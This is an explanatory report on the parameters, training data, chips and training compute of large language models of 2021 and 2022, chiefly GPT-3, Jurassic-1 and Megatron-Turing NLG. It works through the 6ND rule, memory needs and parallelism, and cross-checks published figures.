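# The size of the largest language models of 2021 and 2022: parameters, training data and chips

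## What the three figures measure and how they are connected

A large language model is a program that predicts text one word or piece of a word (a token) at a time. Companies and research groups built many very large ones in 2021 and 2022, and most accounts of them rely on three figures: the number of parameters in the model, the number of tokens it processed in training, and the number of chips used to train it. The largest models had from about 70 billion to more than a trillion parameters. Most were trained on a few hundred billion tokens, and the biggest training runs used thousands of chips.

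Developers published only some of these figures, but the figures are related. The numbers of parameters and training tokens determine, to within a few percent, how much arithmetic a training run needs. The number of chips, their type and the days they ran determine how much arithmetic the hardware could have done. Someone who has most of the figures for a model can therefore often work out a missing one or find one that is wrong.

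Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens, and looks up a long list of numbers for each token in a table. The length of that list is the model's width. The lists then pass through a stack of layers with the same structure. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard version, in which each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, the list for one token takes in information from the lists for other tokens. The feed-forward block expands each list to four times its length and then shrinks it back. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the text that actually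 came next and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right tokens more probable.

The term has since widened. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to large transformers that handle images or commands for other software. Most of the models of 2021 and 2022 handled only text.

### Parameters

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and the count of them is the model's size. Almost all of them sit in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and the dimensions of those matrices follow from two things that developers usually publish, the number of layers and the width. The attention block of a standard layer has four matrices, each as wide and as tall as the width. The feed-forward block has two, each measuring the width by four times the width, which makes another eight width².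 That is where the twelve comes from in the formula of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

To this one adds the vocabulary table, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary, each row as long as the width.

OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), so its layers hold 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion, parameters. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the token table adds 50,257 × 12,288, or 0.6 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion. The paper rounds this to 175 billion in the text and lists 174,600 million in an appendix. Code included in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also counts a table of positions and a few small correction terms in each layer, which changes GPT-3's total only slightly, to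 174.604 billion.

The formula can also be used to find errors. Brown and colleagues' main table gives the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 a width of 5,140. With 40 layers, that makes 12.95 billion parameters, but their appendix lists 12.85 billion. The main table also lists 40 parallel attention "heads" of 128 numbers each, which makes a width of 5,120, and that width gives 12.85 billion parameters. The 5,140 is therefore almost certainly a misprint.

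Kaplan and colleagues leave the vocabulary and position tables out of their parameter counts because this gave cleaner results. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists this choice among the differences between the two much-cited studies in its title. The choice hardly matters for the full-size GPT-3, where the tables hold 0.4 percent of the parameters, but in the smallest version, with 125 million parameters, they hold about a third.

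All this applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only some of its parts, so the parameters it uses for one token, called its active parameters, can be a small fraction of the total. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. A trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a dense model of 175 billion parameters are therefore not directly comparable by total parameter count, although rankings of the period often compared them that way.

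### Tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text that a model processes. One dataset of web text that Kaplan and colleagues used held 96 gigabytes, or 16.2 billion words, which their software split into 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 1.4 tokens per word and a little over four bytes per token. These ratios vary with the language, the kind of text and the vocabulary of tokens, so converting gigabytes to tokens is always a bit rough.

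Corpus size is how much text the developer collected for training, measured in bytes, words or tokens. The number of training tokens is how many tokens the model processed during training. It can be smaller than the corpus if training stopped before the model had gone through all the text, or larger if the model went through some text several times. One full pass through a dataset is called an epoch.

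*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for estimating the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset, when a paper does not report it. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text sequences. The sequence length times the number of sequences in a batch times the number of steps gives the total training tokens, which are then divided by the tokens in the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run had 250,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 131 billion training tokens. Their dataset held 22.2 billion tokens after they had set some aside for testing, so a model that trained on all of it went through it nearly six times.

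A single epoch count usually doesn't describe the larger models well, because developers mixed several sources and drew on them unequally. Raw web text is plentiful but poor, so Brown and colleagues sampled smaller, better collections such as Wikipedia more often. GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of its filtered web text. A model may partly memorise text it sees repeatedly, but Brown and colleagues accepted a little memorisation in exchange for better data. Ho and colleagues cite a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that the benefit of repetition drops sharply once a model has gone through the same data more than about four times.

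A "training data" column in a table of models can refer to different quantities, so readers should check which one it gives. Ho and colleagues considered three: the size of the dataset, the number of tokens processed, and the number of tokens processed with a discount for repeats. They used dataset size in their main analysis for simplicity. Calculating how much arithmetic a training run took requires the number of tokens processed, because processing a sentence a second time takes as much arithmetic as the first.

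Tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters, measures how long a model trained for its size. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. That ratio looked normal until 2022, when DeepMind argued in its Chinchilla paper for a far higher one.

### Chips

In this report, a chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's are called GPUs, Google's TPUs, and Huawei's Ascend. A chip count can refer to three different things.

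A chip count can refer to a cluster, which is all the chips a company has wired together in one place, or to a run, which is the chips that trained a given model. A run may use only part of a cluster. Brown and colleagues write that GPT-3 trained on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", so knowing the size of that cluster isn't enough to work out how many chips GPT-3 used.

The third figure is the number of chips needed to hold one copy of the model during training. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) puts the memory needed at 20 bytes per parameter. This covers the parameter itself, the correction that training computes for it, and running averages that smooth the corrections. A model with 530 billion parameters needs 10.6 terabytes. The largest version of Nvidia's A100, the newest Nvidia chip in wide use at the time, had 80 gigabytes,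 so one copy fills at least 133 of them, not counting the memory for intermediate results. Korthikanti and colleagues used more in practice, running a model of this size on 2,240 A100s, which held eight copies at 280 chips each.

Developers put different layers of each copy of the model on different chips, and also split single matrices within a layer across several chips. They then run several copies at once on different text and combine the corrections. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes a smaller case, in which a model of 1.2 billion parameters fitted on one 32-gigabyte Nvidia V100 chip and a model of 8 billion needed eight. The full test ran 64 copies of the larger model on 512 chips.

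Running more copies of the model speeds up training only up to a point, because each copy needs its own share of every batch, and a batch that is too large can make the finished model worse. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* points out that with 4,000 GPUs, even a batch of 4,000 sequences leaves only one per GPU, which makes the chips work inefficiently.

### Compute from parameters and tokens

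A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The number of FLOP per second is written FLOP/s, and chip makers quote it in teraFLOP/s, or trillions per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final training run. It leaves out trial runs and false starts, which can use a lot of computation. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) mentions one project whose exploratory work used about as much computation as its final run.

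For a dense model, training compute follows from the parameter count and the training tokens. When a token passes through the model, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it ends with the model's prediction. The backward pass then works out the corrections, and it has two jobs. It calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed, which is what training is after. It also calculates how the error would change if each layer's input changed, because the layer below needs that to work out its own corrections. Each job costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four FLOP per parameter. Two and four make six:

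training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In the 6ND rule, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues published the same figure, but they calculated it the same way, so the match doesn't independently confirm it. They also give it as about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, an older unit equal to a thousand trillion FLOP per second for a day.

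The rule leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, because it involves no parameters. This computation grows with the length of the text the model takes in at once. For GPT-3, which takes in up to 2,048 tokens, it adds at most about 3 percent to the estimate. The omission would be serious for very long texts, but the large models of 2021 and 2022 generally took in a few thousand tokens or fewer.

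For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. Reflection AI's Beam model has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in the main phase, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times GPT-3's total. Using all 501.3 billion parameters instead would overestimate the compute by a factor of 21.

### Compute from chips and days

The other way to get at training compute starts from the hardware:

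training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The peak rate is the most FLOP per second that the chip can theoretically do. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chip achieves in training. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time moving numbers in and out of memory and waiting for other chips. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, with introducing both the operation count and this chip-time method for estimating training compute in their 2018 analysis, *AI and Compute*.

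The two methods share no inputs, so each can be used to check the other. One uses the model's size and the amount of training data, and the other uses the hardware and the training time. For T5, a text model that Google trained in 2019, the results are close for such different methods. Brown and colleagues calculated 3.3 × 10²² FLOP by multiplying 11 billion parameters by a trillion tokens and by three FLOP per parameter per token. They used three FLOP instead of six because T5 sends each token through only half of its parameters. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, had the chip records, which showed that T5 ran on 512 TPU v3 chips for 20 days at a measured 45.6 teraFLOP/s per chip. They put the total at 4.05 × 10²² FLOP, a little over a fifth higher. Some gap is expected, because Google's software counted every operation the chips performed, while Brown and colleagues left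 out attention.

Sometimes the figures only appear to be independent. Patterson and colleagues list GPT-3 as taking 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, but they calculated the 14.8 days from OpenAI's total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, its measured speed per chip, and an assumed 10,000 chips, which they based on an Nvidia press release. Multiplying the speed, chips and days together therefore returns OpenAI's total and is not an independent check on it.

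Even when the inputs are independent, the methods can disagree for a good reason, which in this period was often activation recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take up a great deal of memory in a large model. Korthikanti and colleagues looked at four models, from 22 billion to a trillion parameters, and ordinary training of each would have needed more memory per chip than an A100's 80 gigabytes. The usual solution was to discard most of the activations and recalculate them during the backward pass, which some papers call rematerialisation. This amounts to a second forward pass, so the chips perform eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, a third more. In Korthikanti and colleagues' runs, it added 30 to 40 percent to the training time.

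*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) includes the recomputation in its formula, which comes to eight FLOP per parameter per token for a standard model, plus small terms. It reports 140 teraFLOP/s per chip on 1,024 A100s for a model of GPT-3's size. At that speed, training on 300 billion tokens takes 34 days. Leaving out the recomputation and using six FLOP per parameter per token would give an estimate of 25 days.

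There are therefore two measures of utilisation. Model utilisation counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, not recomputed work. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates it as the tokens a system processes per second, divided by the number it would process if its chips ran at their peak rate and did only the required arithmetic. Hardware utilisation also counts recomputed work, so it is higher for the same run. When Korthikanti and colleagues trained their 530-billion-parameter model with full recomputation, model utilisation was 42.1 percent, and hardware utilisation would have been about 56 percent. They then found a way to avoid most of the recomputation, which raised model utilisation to 54.2 percent. Their paper came out in May 2022, so an outsider cannot assume a factor of eight for every run of the period. The chip-time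 method matches the 6ND rule only with model utilisation. With hardware utilisation, it gives the work the chips actually did, so a result about a third above 6ND is more likely to reflect recomputation than a wrong figure.

When nobody has published a model's utilisation, estimating it is also a way to check the other figures. The estimate is the compute from the 6ND rule divided by chips × seconds × peak rate. Measured values from the period range from about 20 percent for GPT-3 on V100s, through 28 to 39 percent for four Google models on TPU v3s, to Korthikanti and colleagues' 54 percent on A100s. An estimate of 5 or 90 percent probably means that one of the inputs is wrong.

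Most of this work outside China ran on four types of chip. Neural network training in this period mainly used 16-bit numbers, so the relevant measure of a chip's speed is its 16-bit rate.

| Chip | Maker | Announced | Memory | Peak 16-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Nvidia | 2017 | 16 or 32 GB | 125 teraFLOP/s |
| TPU v3 | Google | 2018 | 32 GB | 123 teraFLOP/s |
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 | 40 or 80 GB | 312 teraFLOP/s |
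| TPU v4 | Google | 2021 | 32 GB | 275 teraFLOP/s |

The number of chips alone is a poor guide to the size of a training run. A thousand A100s at 42 percent utilisation do about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days, slightly more than GPT-3's training took. A thousand V100s at 20 percent do less than a fifth of that in the same time. Knowing the chips' peak speeds is not enough either, because the V100 and the TPU v3 have nearly equal peak speeds, but Patterson and colleagues' TPU v3 runs achieved between 1.4 and 2 times the speed per chip of GPT-3's V100s. The chip count is close to useless without the length of the run, since 1,000 chips running for 20 weeks do the same work as 10,000 running for two weeks.

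## GPT-3 and Jurassic-1: the model others were measured against

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and for the next two years other developers compared their large models with it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens using 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. These figures come from OpenAI's paper and are reliable. The paper doesn't give a chip count, and the familiar figure of 10,000 chips is an assumption by Patterson and colleagues.

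GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Nvidia's *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model* compares it with GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, which had 1.5 billion, and with a Microsoft model of 17 billion, the largest until then. Nvidia was still using GPT-3 as its standard example in a later post, *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*, which gives its training compute as 314 zettaFLOP. This equals 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the total OpenAI reported.

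### Size and compute

OpenAI's compute total comes from an appendix table of 17 models, in which Brown and colleagues apply the 6ND rule to GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 took between nine and ten times as much compute as T5, which has the second-largest total in the table, at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 has over seven times as many parameters as Facebook's RoBERTa-Large (2.65 billion against 355 million) but took about the same compute, because it trained on 300 billion tokens rather than 2 trillion. Brown and colleagues chose to train larger models on fewer tokens than was usual because of Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law.

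OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens. The commonly quoted figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP covers only the largest version. The seven smaller ones together took about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, which adds another 14 percent.

In a couple of places, including the description of an experiment with news articles, Brown and colleagues say their largest model has 200 billion parameters. The results table for that experiment lists 175 billion, and a model with 96 layers and a width of 12,288 can't have 200 billion. The larger number is presumably left over from a draft.

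### Training data

The text came from five sources. The tokens processed in the table below are each source's share of the 300 billion, and they add up to slightly more than that because Brown and colleagues rounded the shares.

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of training | Tokens processed | Epochs, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 180 billion | 0.44 |
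| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 66 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 24 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 24 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 9 billion | 3.4 |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. OpenAI downloaded 41 monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019, totaling 45 terabytes of compressed text. Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell raw Common Crawl pages from text they considered good, such as Wikipedia and books. They kept mostly the pages that scored well, with some randomness so that a few unusual ones got through. They also removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the datasets by a further 10 percent on average. That left 570 gigabytes of Common Crawl, a little over 1 percent of the download. WebText2 is a set of web pages that OpenAI gathered by following links, and Books1 and Books2 are collections of books from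 the internet that the paper doesn't describe further.

The published epochs should equal the tokens processed divided by the tokens collected. For Common Crawl, 180 billion divided by 410 billion gives 0.44, as in the table. The same calculation gives 2.0 for Books1 and 3.0 for Wikipedia. These differ slightly from the published figures, but rounding can account for the differences because inputs such as "3 billion" and "3%" are coarse.

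For WebText2, 66 divided by 19 is 3.5, not the listed 2.9, and rounding can't explain the difference. It likely comes from an earlier count by Kaplan and colleagues, who found 22.9 billion tokens in WebText2, since 66 divided by 22.9 is 2.9. OpenAI may have calculated the epochs from that count and then listed the dataset's size after removing duplicates. The discrepancy is small and affects neither the training tokens nor the compute.

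The table also gives a rough count of the distinct text GPT-3 processed. The model went through all of WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia at least once, plus about 180 billion tokens of Common Crawl and 24 billion of Books2. That is about 238 billion distinct tokens, and the other 62 billion were repeats.

People cite three different data sizes for GPT-3: 300 billion tokens, about 500 billion tokens and 570 gigabytes. Only the first is the number of tokens the model was trained on.

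The 500 billion figure is the rounded size of the corpus, 499 billion tokens, which is the sum of the second column. Zong and Krishnamachari (2022), in *A Survey on GPT-3*, write that the model "was trained on around 500 billion tokens". *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of the GPT models, gives the figure as "500 billion words called 'Common Crawl'", which confuses tokens with words and treats five sources as one. At about 1.4 tokens per word, 500 billion tokens is about 360 billion words. Using the corpus size as the number of training tokens in the 6ND rule would give 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is two-thirds too much.

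The 570-gigabyte figure is better sourced. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) write in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* that GPT-3 "was trained on 570 gigabytes of text". Two of the four worked at OpenAI, and one of them, Jack Clark, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. But 570 gigabytes is the size of only the filtered Common Crawl data, and the other four sources supplied 40 percent of the training tokens.

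The 570 gigabytes is almost certainly the size of a compressed file. Brown and colleagues equate it with roughly 400 billion tokens, which would be 1.4 bytes per token, too few for English text. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021), in *Jurassic-1*, measured 0.225 tokens per byte for GPT-3's vocabulary on a sample of Common Crawl, or about 4.4 bytes per token. At that rate, 410 billion tokens take up 1.8 terabytes. That is about three times 570 gigabytes, an ordinary ratio for compressed text, and Brown and colleagues describe the original 45 terabytes as compressed.

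The 570 gigabytes is a compressed size, so comparing it with an uncompressed figure for another model is misleading. Tamkin and colleagues compare it with 40 gigabytes for GPT-2, which makes GPT-3's data look 14 times as large. GPT-3's whole corpus would be about 2.2 terabytes uncompressed, so if GPT-2's 40 gigabytes is plain text, the real ratio is about 55.

*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022) gives GPT-3's training data as "over 300 billion tokens of text or 45 TB", but 45 terabytes was the size before filtering, and 300 billion tokens of English is about 1.3 terabytes.

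### The chip count

Brown and colleagues disclose only that the models trained on V100s, in part of a cluster that Microsoft provided. Microsoft had announced a supercomputer for OpenAI on 19 May 2020, the date of The Next Web's *Microsoft just built 'one of the top five most powerful' supercomputers*. According to Microsoft, it had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores. The announcement mentions neither GPT-3 nor the type of GPU. Later that year, Microsoft's *Bringing AI supercomputing to customers* credited GPT-3 to "this supercomputer" but didn't give the number of GPUs in the run. The 10,000 figure is therefore poor evidence of how many GPUs trained GPT-3, though it is good evidence of the machine's size.

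Patterson and colleagues came to the question because they wanted to estimate the energy that training used. They had the total compute from the paper, and OpenAI told them that each V100 ran at 24.6 teraFLOP/s. Those two numbers fix the amount of chip time:

3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.28 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 148,000 chip-days

The total of 148,000 chip-days is enough to calculate the energy used. At 330 watts per chip, plus 10 percent for running the data centre, it comes to about 1,290 megawatt-hours, however many chips share the work. But their table comparing GPT-3 with Google's models also had rows for the number of chips and the number of days. They explain that "we need one number", and use the 10,000 chips from Nvidia's press release. Dividing 148,000 chip-days by 10,000 chips gives their 14.8 days.

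With 1,000 chips the same division gives 148 days, and the compute, speed and energy don't change. Patterson and colleagues note that two weeks on 10,000 GPUs and 20 weeks on 1,000 are equivalent for their purposes, but this caveat is in an appendix, and readers can easily copy the 10,000 from the table without it.

Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) had reached a very different estimate for GPT-3 the year before in *Carbontracker*, which presents a tool for tracking the energy use of training. They didn't have OpenAI's measured speed, so they assumed the fastest version of the V100 running at its peak rate of 130 teraFLOP/s. This gave 27,956 chip-days, which they describe as about 310 GPUs running for 90 days.

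GPT-3's chips achieved only about a fifth of that rate, so the run needed 5.3 times as much chip time as Anthony and colleagues calculated. Finishing in 90 days would have taken about 1,640 V100s. Their energy estimate of 189 megawatt-hours is too low by an even larger factor because they also assumed each chip drew less power than OpenAI measured.

Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, made a better estimate in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, the source of the often-repeated claim that training GPT-3 would take 355 years on a single V100. That is about 130,000 chip-days and implies a speed of 28 teraFLOP/s, not far above the actual speed. Lambda put the cost at $4.6 million, while the later Nvidia post mentions estimates of about $12 million. Both estimates are for the same total compute, so the difference probably comes mainly from the assumed price of a chip-hour.

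The dates suggest that GPT-3 was trained on well over 1,000 chips, provided Patterson and colleagues' table is right that the run took place in 2020. Brown and colleagues published their paper that May, so training and testing together took five months at most. At the measured speed, 310 chips would have needed 477 days, which is too long. A thousand chips would have needed 148 days, almost the whole time between New Year and publication, leaving little time to test the finished model on more than two dozen datasets. The number of chips would be higher still if OpenAI's figure of 24.6 teraFLOP/s includes recomputed work, because the run would then have taken about a third more chip time.

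GPT-3 was trained on "part of" a cluster, which means fewer than 10,000 chips if the cluster was the machine Microsoft had announced. Memory and batch size don't lower that limit. At 20 bytes per parameter, one copy of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 terabytes, or at least 109 32-gigabyte V100s, so 10,000 chips could have held around 90 copies. Each training step used 3.2 million tokens in sequences of 2,048, or about 17 sequences per copy, which is workable. The run therefore used between about 1,000 and 10,000 chips, and a table that lists 10,000 for GPT-3 is giving the upper limit.

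### Jurassic-1

In August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1, the first model in this report built as a direct counterpart to GPT-3. The larger of its two versions, J1-Jumbo, has 178 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* correctly reported this as "3 billion more than GPT-3". Nearly all of the difference is in the vocabulary table.

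J1-Jumbo has 76 layers and a width of 13,824. The formula from the previous section gives 12 × 76 × 13,824², or 174.3 billion, parameters in its layers, compared with 173.9 billion in GPT-3's. J1-Jumbo's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and GPT-3's has 50,000, so its embedding table has 3.6 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion. The total is 177.9 billion, which matches the published figure.

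Lieber and colleagues gave Jurassic-1 fewer layers than GPT-3, which has 96, and made each one wider. A theoretical paper by Levine and colleagues had argued that a model of this size should have about 80 layers, and wider ones. AI21 chose 76 so that it could divide the layers into groups of equal work for different chips. On the same hardware, each training step was only 1.5 percent faster than GPT-3's, but text generation was up to 23 percent faster, because a chip can do the work within a wide layer in parallel but has to go through the layers one after another.

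Jurassic-1's larger vocabulary affects the data figure more. It includes whole phrases, so "bank accounts" or "National Public Radio" can be a single token. Lieber and colleagues measured 0.163 tokens per byte of English text, compared with 0.227 for GPT-3's vocabulary, a reduction of 28 percent.

J1-Jumbo and GPT-3 each trained on 300 billion tokens, but J1-Jumbo's tokens hold more text on average. In English, 300 billion of them correspond to about 1.8 terabytes, which is 39 percent more than the roughly 1.3 terabytes for GPT-3's. The difference is smaller for computer code and scientific papers, and AI21 didn't publish its mix of sources, so 39 percent is only a guide to how much more text J1-Jumbo trained on. Lieber and colleagues say that the text came from publicly available sources and that they tried, in part, to reproduce the structure of GPT-3's data.

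By the 6ND rule, training Jurassic-1 took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 2 percent more than GPT-3. Lieber and colleagues report that both models averaged 66.7 percent on ten tests without worked examples. Some observers had expected a bigger step 15 months after GPT-3. *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post from the week of the release, points out that earlier trends would have given any successor to GPT-3 at least ten times as many parameters.

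AI21's only disclosure about hardware, in a footnote, was that training ran "on over 800 GPUs over many months". It didn't name the type of GPU. At the speed OpenAI measured for GPT-3, 800 V100s would have needed 188 days, or about six months, to perform the training computation. The same number of A100s at 40 percent utilisation would have finished in 37 days. "Many months" fits the V100 much better, unless AI21 was also counting trial runs and interruptions.

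## Megatron-Turing NLG: 530 billion parameters on Nvidia GPUs

In October 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3 or Jurassic-1. They trained it on 270 billion tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The parameter and token counts come from the developers and agree with the other details they published. The number of GPUs is less certain. Reported figures range from 2,240 to 4,480, and it is unclear from the developers' paper which one applies to the full training run.

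The name comes from Nvidia's Megatron software and Turing NLG, Microsoft's earlier 17-billion-parameter model. Megatron-Turing NLG has 105 layers and a width of 20,480, so its layers hold 12 × 105 × 20,480², or 528.5 billion, parameters. Nvidia had run speed tests that spring on a model with the same dimensions. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* lists that model's vocabulary as 51,200 tokens, which adds about 1 billion parameters and brings the total to 529.6 billion.

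### Why the model needs so much memory

Training takes far more memory than the finished model does. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* breaks down the 20 bytes per parameter like this:

| Stored for each parameter | 16-bit copy | 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter itself | 2 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Its correction | 2 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Two running averages that smooth the corrections | none | 4 + 4 bytes |

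The chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers because it is faster. But each training step changes a parameter only slightly, and rounding to 16 bits can erase the change, so the software also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each parameter.

At that rate the model needs 10.6 terabytes, or at least 133 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. The 16-bit parameters alone would fill 14.

The intermediate results of the forward pass come on top of this. Korthikanti and colleagues give a formula for the bytes they take up in one layer:

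bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences, h the width and a the number of attention heads. Megatron-Turing NLG has 128 heads and takes in 2,048 tokens, so the bracket equals 34 + 64 = 98. One sequence needs 4.1 gigabytes per layer, or about 430 gigabytes for all 105 layers. With recomputation, the chips store only the input to each layer, at 2 bytes per number instead of 98, so one sequence needs 8.8 gigabytes for all layers.

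Each full-size training step used 1,920 sequences. Even with recomputation, holding the layer inputs for all 1,920 at once would take 16.9 terabytes, more than the parameters and everything stored with them take up. The software therefore splits each batch into microbatches, which can be as small as one sequence. It adds up the corrections from the microbatches and frees each one's memory after its backward pass.

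### Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across eight GPUs. The feed-forward block expands a token's list of 20,480 numbers to 81,920 and then shrinks it back. Each GPU holds an eighth of the first matrix's columns and multiplies the input by them to get 10,240 of the 81,920 numbers. It also holds the matching rows of the second matrix, so it can continue with its own 10,240 numbers without waiting for the other GPUs. Each GPU ends up with a list of 20,480 partial sums, and the eight GPUs add their lists together to get the result. In the attention block, each GPU handles 16 of the 128 heads, and the GPUs again add their partial sums at the end.

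The GPUs that share a layer have to exchange results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, for every microbatch. Nvidia's servers each contain eight A100s connected by very fast links, but the links between servers are slower, so the developers split each layer across only the eight GPUs in one server.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different servers. Megatron-Turing NLG has 35 groups of three layers, called stages, each on its own server. The first server runs a microbatch through its three layers and passes the result to the second server, and so on. Each GPU passes roughly a tenth as much data between stages as it exchanges for tensor parallelism.

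With only one microbatch in the pipeline, 34 of the 35 servers would be idle at any moment. The first server therefore starts on the next microbatch as soon as it has passed on the previous one. Some idle time remains at the start of each batch, when the later servers are waiting for work. There is more at the end, because the backward pass runs from the last server to the first, so the later servers finish before the earlier ones. The pipeline has to empty before the next batch because all the parameters change together. If every stage takes equally long, each server works for as many time slots as there are microbatches (MB), and the whole batch takes that many slots plus one fewer than the number of pipeline stages (PP):

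efficiency = MB ÷ (MB + PP − 1)

Data parallelism means running several copies of the model, each on its own share of the batch. With eight copies, each processes 240 of the batch's 1,920 sequences. At one sequence per microbatch, the pipeline's efficiency is 240 ÷ (240 + 34), or 87.6 percent, so the GPUs are idle about an eighth of the time. A single copy processing all 1,920 sequences would reach 98.3 percent, but training would take most of a year.

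One copy of the model takes 280 GPUs, with eight GPUs per layer and 35 stages. This is about twice the minimum of 133. The stages can only be equal if their number divides 105, the number of layers. With 15 stages, each GPU would need 88 gigabytes for the parameters and everything stored with them, which is more than it has. With 21 stages it would need 63 gigabytes, which might just work. With 35 it needs 38 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room for intermediate results.

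Even that isn't enough memory to avoid recomputation. The first server sends 35 microbatches down the pipeline before the first one comes back, and it has to store data for each of them. By Korthikanti and colleagues' formulas, storing all the intermediate results would take about 92 gigabytes on each of the server's GPUs, even with the layers split eight ways, while storing only the layer inputs takes 8.8 gigabytes.

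An alternative method, Microsoft's ZeRO-3, spreads the parameters over all the GPUs, and each GPU fetches parameters as it needs them. When Nvidia tested it without tensor or pipeline parallelism on a 530-billion-parameter model and 2,240 GPUs, the estimated training time for 300 billion tokens was 140 days. Splitting the model as described above reduced the estimate to 42 days, because the servers exchanged less data.

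### Training data

Microsoft and Nvidia collected 339 billion tokens from 15 sources. Eleven of the sources came from the Pile, an open collection of text by the research group EleutherAI. The companies added two Common Crawl snapshots, which they filtered themselves, and two older collections of news and stories.

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of training | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 14.8 billion | 19.3% | 3.6 |
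| Common Crawl, snapshot 2021-04 | 82.6 billion | 15.7% | 0.5 |
| Books3 | 25.7 billion | 14.3% | 1.5 |
| Common Crawl, snapshot 2020-50 | 68.7 billion | 13.0% | 0.5 |
| Pile-CC (also from Common Crawl) | 49.8 billion | 9.4% | 0.5 |
| RealNews | 21.9 billion | 9.0% | 1.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 11.6 billion | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| Wikipedia | 4.2 billion | 4.8% | 3.2 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 4.4 billion | 2.9% | 1.8 |
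| GitHub | 24.3 billion | 1.6% | 0.2 |
| ArXiv | 20.8 billion | 1.4% | 0.2 |
| BookCorpus2 | 1.5 billion | 1.0% | 1.8 |
| Gutenberg | 2.7 billion | 0.9% | 0.9 |
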